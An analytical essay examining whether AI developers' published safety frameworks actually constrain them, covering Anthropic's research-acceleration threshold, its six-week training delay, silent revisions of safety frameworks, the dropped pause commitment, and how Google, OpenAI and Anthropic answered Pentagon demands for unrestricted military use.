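Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusually precise. The company reaches it if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second condition is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

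Doubling the rate of progress has a large effect because progress compounds. In the policy's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods in a year, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, it would make two years' progress in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic revised this threshold on 8 July 2026. Under the new text, steady or slowing progress would not cross it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The August risk report assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July, one week after the revision. That timing justifies some suspicion, but the revision didn't rule out a crossing, because Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

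According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

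A reader of the public version would have learned which side of the threshold Anthropic thought its models were on, but not how close they were to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic therefore had considerable discretion even with a precise numerical threshold, because it chose how to measure the acceleration and how much doubt to report.

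METR published this review on 5 November together with a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and that it attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Given that range, observed progress alone might or might not have crossed the threshold.

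Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, and METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and how much they mattered. METR had worked under stricter terms for an earlier review of the report's section on misaligned AI. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have vetoed that review's publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

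Anthropic's own position changed within days. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told prospective investors in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, judged from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing for its stock market listing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

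The policy allows this because it covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes. The wording also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without conceding that its August report had been wrong. New evidence may not explain the change, because Anthropic had presumably read METR's findings before it decided what to redact. The published criticism is a more likely cause, as is the risk of being sued for misleading investors in such a filing.

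Under the RSP, crossing the threshold committed Anthropic to completing ambitious security research, keeping comprehensive logs of its AI development and assessing Claude's alignment systematically. If it redacted important parts of a risk report, it also had to submit the full report to an outside reviewer. But declaring that the threshold had been crossed did not automatically require Anthropic to stop training.

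### The six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of material. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

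No published policy required it. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite had removed a broader commitment to pause, and the July version of the RSP requires a delay in only two situations:

- Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own precautions are weaker than theirs.

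Neither description seems to fit November 2026. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to be confident that nobody would soon catch up. The incidents at OpenAI were not strong evidence that all competitors had the risks under control. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the steps Anthropic had taken "voluntary and unilateral", and the company hoped to formalise them over time.

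The RSP might have influenced the delay without requiring it. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says guide its planning, though it doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't. For models that cross the research threshold, the recommendations call for much stronger protection of the weights and good evidence that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic planned to use the six weeks for the same two purposes.

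Amodei's writing may also have influenced the decision to delay training. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve AI more slowly. Starting to train the next model on schedule two months later would have looked hypocritical, which Elster's work suggests people often try to avoid. But if Amodei was already worried enough to delay the training, the essay only expressed that worry and did not constrain the decision.

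The cost is hard to judge. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in the preceding months. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company had paused general release of new advanced models. These are substantial commitments for a company that sells access to its models.

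The six-week training delay may itself have little effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the median result, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run is delayed, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

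Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, still considered a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. But a short delay can be a real sacrifice for the company, so its small effect on the danger doesn't settle whether the company delayed for a moral reason.

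Other explanations deserve checking. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one training run and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception. Training schedules written before November would be better evidence than either argument, especially if they gave a planned start date. A third reader pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount that autumn, so Anthropic would have lost less ground by waiting.

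Concern for its reputation could also explain why Anthropic delayed the training. It announced the delay 11 days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the debut, and days earlier a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Executives could not have counted on that rise when they postponed the training, but it suggests investors didn't regard the delay as very expensive.

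In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. The leader has less to lose if everyone slows down together. This is a good reason to be suspicious of Amodei's September essay, but a weaker objection to the November delay, which slowed only Anthropic.

January will be a better test. Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If Anthropic still waits when that work is unfinished and OpenAI is about to release a stronger model, commercial convenience will be a much less likely explanation for the delay.

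### What companies do about outsiders' findings

These cases attracted attention because the companies acted. A fairer approach would be to start from the dangers people found and count how often a company acted. Stephen Casper and colleagues attempted this in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). They collected 449 reports on advanced AI models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings.

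They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. For 154 (86%) of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. To count, a response had to be a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to credit the finding explicitly. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 findings had some documented influence on government policy, but only one led to binding action.

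This is good evidence that companies rarely disclose how they respond to outside criticism, but weaker evidence that they ignore it. A company may fix a problem quietly because describing the repair would help attackers or expose the company to a lawsuit. It may also fix the problem without crediting the evaluator, or take a measure the researchers considered too small.

The count alone therefore leaves the true response rate very uncertain. Companies documented adequate responses to 25 findings, or 14%. If they also responded adequately to half of the other 154 without documenting it, the true rate would be 57%, and if they did so for all of them it would be 100%. We can't tell from the study which of these figures is closest.

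A documented response also doesn't prove that the finding caused it. A developer might already have planned the safeguard and mentioned the evaluator out of courtesy. An evaluator can also influence a decision without being acknowledged. METR's criticism may well have led Anthropic to declare its research threshold met, but the company's November filing gave expected progress as the reason. A researcher who counted only explicit acknowledgements would miss any such influence.

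Repeating the original tests on later models would help show whether the company acted on the evaluators' findings. If a reported weakness is still there a year later, the company probably did nothing effective about it. If it has disappeared, the investigator can ask when the company began fixing it, and whether similar weaknesses that no outsider had reported disappeared at the same time. If only the reported weaknesses improved, that would suggest the evaluators' findings led to the fixes.

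## Reading how safety frameworks are revised

A company that finds a safety threshold inconvenient can change it before violating it, and outsiders generally can't block the change. Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore comply fully with a framework that never made it do anything it disliked. An investigator who looks only for violations would miss this, and has to compare successive versions to see which commitments lasted after they became inconvenient.

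A weakened promise is ambiguous evidence about whether the promise constrained the company. The company chose to change the text rather than follow it, but it would have had little reason to loosen a promise it already felt free to ignore. So the old wording probably had some force, perhaps because staff took it seriously or lawyers feared that someone would hold the company to it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Some commitments seemed to have weakened over time without clear justification. The researchers noted that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or retreating from them unless it publishes its changes and the reasons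 for them. Vague wording makes this harder. If a company states how much risk it will accept, readers can see when it starts accepting more, but every company scored below 25% on defining that limit.

### Counting the changes companies don't mention

OpenAI has argued that a company that publishes its rules has to make any change to them explicit. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how explicit changes to safety frameworks have been. It traces 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies and compares each change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement.

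A commitment is any statement binding the company to a practice, however weakly. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Zhu then asked what someone who read only the company's account would learn:

- A change is announced if the reader would learn that the commitment changed and in which direction. Naming a specific group of commitments and saying which way they moved is enough.
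- It is partly announced if the account identifies the commitment or its group, but not the direction or substance of the change.
- It is silent if the account doesn't identify even the group.

| Company | Change | The company's account | Zhu's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | High-risk models go from "do not release" to release with safeguards | States the change | Announced |
| Microsoft | Staff discuss improving the framework every 12 months, not every six | "Adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
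| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research loses its example of a doubling | Definitions "sharpened" | Partly announced |
| OpenAI | A promise to keep enabling outside research and government access becomes discretionary | No mention | Silent |

There are two versions of the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

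Anthropic's rewrite of its RSP in February 2026, from version 2.2 to version 3.0, made 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27:

strict rate = (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 58 ÷ 86 = 0.67

lenient rate = 27 ÷ 86 = 0.31

One of the 27 silent changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The list in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had one entry, hacking. Anthropic had promised to assess it and to consider releasing models with advanced hacking skills in stages or with tiered access. Anthropic deleted the passage in February but still restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview two months later.

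In both versions of the policy, Anthropic also promised a changelog recording how each new version differed from the last. The entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long. The first calls it a comprehensive rewrite, and the second links to a blog post. Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its eight revisions, but not for this one. A redline of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but Anthropic could have listed the commitments it dropped.

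xAI made four of the twelve revisions and published no account of them, so no rate can be calculated for those four. For the other eight, companies did not fully identify 252 of the 392 material changes, a strict rate of 64%. These included 118 changes that they did not mention at all, a lenient rate of 30% of the 392.

Across all twelve revisions, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments, and 230 of those changes (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. These figures exclude 173 new commitments. Counting every new commitment as a strengthening would lower the share to 48%, so the companies were not simply dismantling their frameworks. But commitments differ in importance, and a company that drops a promise to stop training may not make up for it by promising to publish a report.

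Companies were also less clear about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one:

| | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in revisions with an account | 187 | 54 |
| Not fully identified (strict) | 130 (70%) | 28 (52%) |
| Not mentioned at all (lenient) | 61 (33%) | 16 (30%) |

The bottom row is nearly even, and the difference could easily be chance. Companies left out the two kinds of change about equally often, but when they mentioned a weakening, they were more likely to be vague about it. Zhu thinks this fits the theory of decoupling but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, because changelog writers may simply be more enthusiastic about new measures.

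The study's most serious limitation is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model helped with the first pass, Zhu settled disputed cases, and further runs of Claude models checked the results. Zhu had also written the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test.

Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but less well about how fully companies had announced them. Agreement about the announcements was 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

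The strict rate still seems fairly robust. For the changes in that sample, it was 58% using Zhu's codes and 52% and 55% using the other models'. Counting changed sections of a framework instead of individual commitments gives 49%. The lenient rate is much less stable, since it fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. A reasonable conclusion is that companies fail to clearly identify between half and two-thirds of their material changes. We can't say whether that is unusually bad, because nobody has measured standards in other industries in the same way.

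### Anthropic gives up its commitment to pause

The silent revision rate measures whether companies disclose changes, so a company could announce every change while abandoning all its promises that are hard to keep. Anthropic explained the most important change in version 3.0 of its RSP at length.

In the first RSP, in 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for them. Version 2.2 still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. If a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. As a last resort, it would delete a model's weights.

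Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. For AI that could help experts make new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced groups couldn't exploit the model or steal its weights. It expects this to require security against attackers as capable as some states. Anthropic itself plans to apply its existing level of protection to more uses, identify the most worrying threats and advise policymakers on detecting them.

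Anthropic now promises to delay its work only if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors have strong safety measures. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a competitor adopts at a similar cost, but not necessarily to delay a model until it has done so.

Anthropic replaced the broader commitment to pause with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls ambitious but not "hard commitments", and the company will grade its own progress towards them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

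Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the cautious one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic also described what had gone wrong with the old policy. It had expected thresholds to give clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act. But once its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer show that the risk was low, though the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic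 considered defining future safeguards so that compliance would be easy, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. If so, the policy may have affected what staff were willing to conclude about a model as well as what they did with it. Removing those consequences could make Anthropic more honest in its reports but also leave it freer to proceed.

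### Whether the promise had been unconditional

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He quotes an earlier online exchange in which someone complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus.

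Hubinger answers that he was describing the policy's limits, not promising that they would never change. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the text. The policy's escape clause also became broader over time. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world.

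The written promise was therefore always conditional, although some employees evidently spoke as if it weren't. But the old clause applied only when someone else was already creating the danger. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to reach its thresholds first. The critics are right that this is more than a clarification, and GovAI agrees that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding.

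Mowshowitz still thinks it was better to admit the change than to break the promise quietly later. He also says that almost nobody wants Anthropic to keep its promise to pause if pausing would make no sense. The complaint is mainly about trust. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause commitment has lost something, even if dropping it was wise.

GovAI observes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Under the old policy, the company set demanding future requirements and could lower them if rivals did less. Now it starts with modest requirements and will raise them if rivals do more or if it is clearly ahead. Anthropic kept the requirements it had already worked to meet and dropped those that would have been much more burdensome later. This is consistent with Anthropic having learned which safeguards were feasible, but also with it keeping promises only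 until they become too burdensome.

### Learning or rationalisation?

As the census case showed, a sound argument for a decision may not be the reason for it. One test is whether the argument depends on something the company learned after it made the promise. The argument from competition doesn't, since Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that it probably couldn't meet some later requirements alone, and hoped governments would be coordinating by the time it reached them. The arguments from unclear test results and the slow political response more plausibly do, because nobody could have been sure of either in 2023.

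The timing is mixed evidence. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had by his own account been pushing for it since February 2025, so the rewrite was not a last-minute excuse for one release. But this also means that Anthropic kept publishing the old commitment for a year while he argued against it.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. The timing was convenient for the company, which had admitted two weeks earlier that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed that threshold. Anthropic kept only a much higher threshold, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Risk Reports may cover much of the same ground, so the practical loss could be small, but automating entry-level research no longer triggers a requirement that the company show the risk from harmful goals is acceptable.

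Experience should also sometimes show that a rule was too weak. By Zhu's count, the rewrite weakened, removed or relocated 56 existing commitments, strengthened four, and added 26 new ones. Lessons deserve some suspicion when nearly all of them make existing promises easier to keep, though the old policy may have been too rigid.

Records of the alternatives Anthropic considered would help settle the question. GovAI suggests two fairly undemanding promises that the company could have made whatever its rivals did: a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals, and board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Neither conflicts with the argument about competition. If drafts show that staff examined such options and found practical problems, that would suggest the company revised its framework because of what it had learned. If nobody discussed them,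 it would look more as though Anthropic wanted to be free of constraints in general.

Anthropic's reasons also imply predictions about its later conduct. If it dropped the pause because companies can't solve the problem alone, it should press hard for rules that bind all of them. GovAI thought in March that Anthropic was doing less than this reasoning called for. Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down fits the stated reason better.

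The six-week training delay in November is harder to interpret. Anthropic was evidently able to slow down alone for a while, but six weeks may be far less than the old policy would have required at higher levels of capability. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

The Roadmap is another test. In version 3.0, Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't meet it, and it keeps old Roadmaps online so that readers can check. By April it had met two goals, launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report. Those were relatively easy, and later goals that require the projects to succeed will be more informative.

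An early change to the new safeguards is less encouraging. In Version 3.0, Anthropic promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and noted that these employees could object if the public version left out too much. In July 2026, it reduced the requirement to at least 200 employees. Anthropic disclosed the change but gave no reason in its summary. Two hundred readers may be enough, especially if they include safety researchers. But without a reason, outsiders can't judge whether the company had learned something or just found the wider circulation inconvenient.

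### Promises that depend on competitors

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model rated High or Critical without comparable protection. Zhu codes this as an announced weakening because OpenAI listed it in the changelog. OpenAI did not list a new footnote under which a model fine-tuned or otherwise derived from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safeguards.

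The case for such a clause is similar to Anthropic's argument. If a dangerous capability is already available without safeguards, one company's restrictions may inconvenience its customers while protecting hardly anyone. But the argument is weaker when the rival's model is less capable, harder to obtain or likely to be withdrawn soon, so it matters a great deal who decides whether two models are comparable.

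Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. Suppose one developer releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards. A second relaxes its own safeguards in response, and a third cites both to justify doing the same. The second and third can each act within their published frameworks without deciding that the total risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also lets the company consider how much risk its models add relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release them.

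Such a clause can still constrain a company when its competitors are careful or far behind. To find out whether it does, an investigator could look for a release where a rival had already lowered its safeguards but the company kept its own. If the company relaxed its safeguards instead, the investigator could use the dates of internal messages to tell whether staff assessed the rival's model before deciding to launch, or decided first and then looked for a competitor to cite.

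## Comparing responses to military demands at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include a right to "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all faced some version of this demand, and all three had at some point set written limits on military use. Google and OpenAI had already removed their broadest limits and accepted the demand, while Anthropic still had limits in force with the Pentagon and refused.

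We would expect this pattern if written limits constrain companies, but also if the limits had no effect and the leaders who most disliked certain military uses were the ones who kept their limits in writing. The history of each text helps distinguish these explanations.

### Google's weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and several resigned. On 1 June Google told staff it would not renew the contract. Six days later it published its AI Principles, which included pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

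The principles therefore can't explain why Google left Maven, but staff pressure can. Leaving also meant giving up little revenue, since The Next Web puts the contract's value at a few million dollars. The pledge turned that decision into a general but fairly narrow rule, as Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google also said it would not have joined Maven under the new principles, though it had described the work as non-offensive, and one could argue that sorting drone footage is not building a weapon.

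The first big test came that October, when Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a $10 billion contract to supply the Pentagon with cloud computing. Oman Observer's *Google drops out of bidding for $10bn Pentagon data deal* (2018) quotes two reasons: Google "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles, and parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications.

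This time the text came before the decision, so it could have constrained Google. But the missing certifications might have ruled the company out anyway. Girl Geek X's *Google drops out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud competition* reports that the Tech Workers Coalition credited "sustained" pressure from employees. The coalition campaigns for employees to have more say, so it had a reason to credit them.

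Google's later conduct suggests that the certifications and the form of the contract mattered more than the principles. Google had said it would have bid for parts of JEDI if the Pentagon had divided the work. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021, and in December 2022 it awarded a replacement contract worth up to $9 billion to four companies, including Google. Google's weapons pledge had not changed since 2018. A defender of the principles could answer that a shared contract lets Google decline individual tasks, which would address its original worry about how the Pentagon might use its services. If so, the pledge affected which military work Google would accept, but not whether it would work for the military.

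Google removed the pledge in February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security. In the revised principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law instead of listing things it would not build. The blog post gave a good reason to work with armed forces, which the old principles already allowed, but little reason to build weapons.

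Google's pledge had probably discouraged some projects, because Google would have gained little by deleting a pledge that everyone inside the company ignored. However, Fortune (2026) reports that the Maven protests made Google wary of any defence work. That wariness might have discouraged the same projects even without a pledge.

After Google removed the pledge, any refusal must have had another cause. On 11 February 2026 it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. Google gave a lack of resources as its reason, but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. Like the earlier vetoes at Google Cloud, this refusal didn't depend on a published rule against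 the product. Publicity is a poor explanation because Google didn't seek credit for the refusal, but managers may have wanted to avoid another revolt by staff.

Bloomberg published that story on 28 April, the same day news broke of a much larger agreement. According to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google would let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees had asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse. The Decoder reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, and that legal experts do not consider the contract's safety clauses binding. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* adds that Google still thinks nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human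 oversight. That is an opinion about what its customer should do, whereas in 2018 Google had promised to limit its own conduct.

The protest was smaller than in 2018, although the company was much larger, and the business at stake was worth far more than Maven. Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work* (2026) argues that Google had also seen the government punish Anthropic and concluded that refusing could bring similar punishment. That fear may have contributed in April, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Google had already accepted "all lawful uses" on another Pentagon platform before the government took any action against Anthropic, as Albergotti reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (2026).

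### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024 OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version prohibited harming oneself or others, with developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the deletion. When The Intercept asked about it for *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), a spokesman first said that OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

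The later explanation is more convincing, since OpenAI could have made the policy more readable without removing the three words that ruled out a large customer. It also suggests that OpenAI changed the policy to fit what it was already doing. Army Technology quotes the company as saying that it was "already working with DARPA" and that the old policy left unclear whether such projects were allowed. The ban had not stopped OpenAI from starting the work, though it evidently bothered someone at the company enough to change the wording.

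The ban also did not keep OpenAI's models away from the military. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarises a *Wired* report that the Pentagon had experimented with the models as early as 2023 through Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. The ban may still have prevented direct sales, but in 2023 OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban.

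Defence work grew after the deletion. In August 2024 Microsoft and Palantir, a data company with many military customers, began offering American defence and intelligence agencies services built on GPT-4 for use in classified settings, according to Fortune (2024). That December OpenAI agreed to help the weapons maker Anduril defend against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI presented the Anduril project as defensive, so its remaining rule against weapons did not prevent it.

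In February 2026 OpenAI made ChatGPT available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools, and agreed to allow "all lawful uses". Albergotti reports that the company had spent months considering whether its employees would tolerate this. Some of them favoured the deal because they didn't want Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, to gain an advantage. Staff opinion seems to have delayed the decision more than any written rule did.

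Later that month OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists three "red lines" that don't quite match the relevant parts of the contract it quotes.

| OpenAI's red line | What the contract prohibits |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law |
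| No directing autonomous weapons | Independently directing such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Making high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules |

The red lines are unconditional, but each clause depends on government rules. If Pentagon policy allowed a weapon to fire without human control, the weapons clause would not prohibit OpenAI's models from directing it. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claims about surveillance "misleading at best".

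OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed it, so the government can't loosen the limits by changing those laws or policies later. It also relies on technical controls. The Pentagon can reach the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. OpenAI also runs its own safety software and has engineers with security clearance working alongside the government. These controls could matter more than the contract's wording, but outsiders can't check them. The Intercept (2026) observed that the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of what it secured.

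The published red lines may still have had some effect. Critics used them over the following weekend to show what the contract lacked, and on 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment. The new clause prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources, and the Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use the service. This resembles Elster's civilising force of hypocrisy, because OpenAI had claimed a principle in public and had to move its contract closer to it. However, neither side probably had to concede much, since OpenAI says the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use its models for it.

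### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the terms. The Pentagon's version of the usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply. OpenAI later got weaker wording but more control over the software.

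In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions as a condition of putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address.

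On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

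The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the government had never before applied this designation to an American company.

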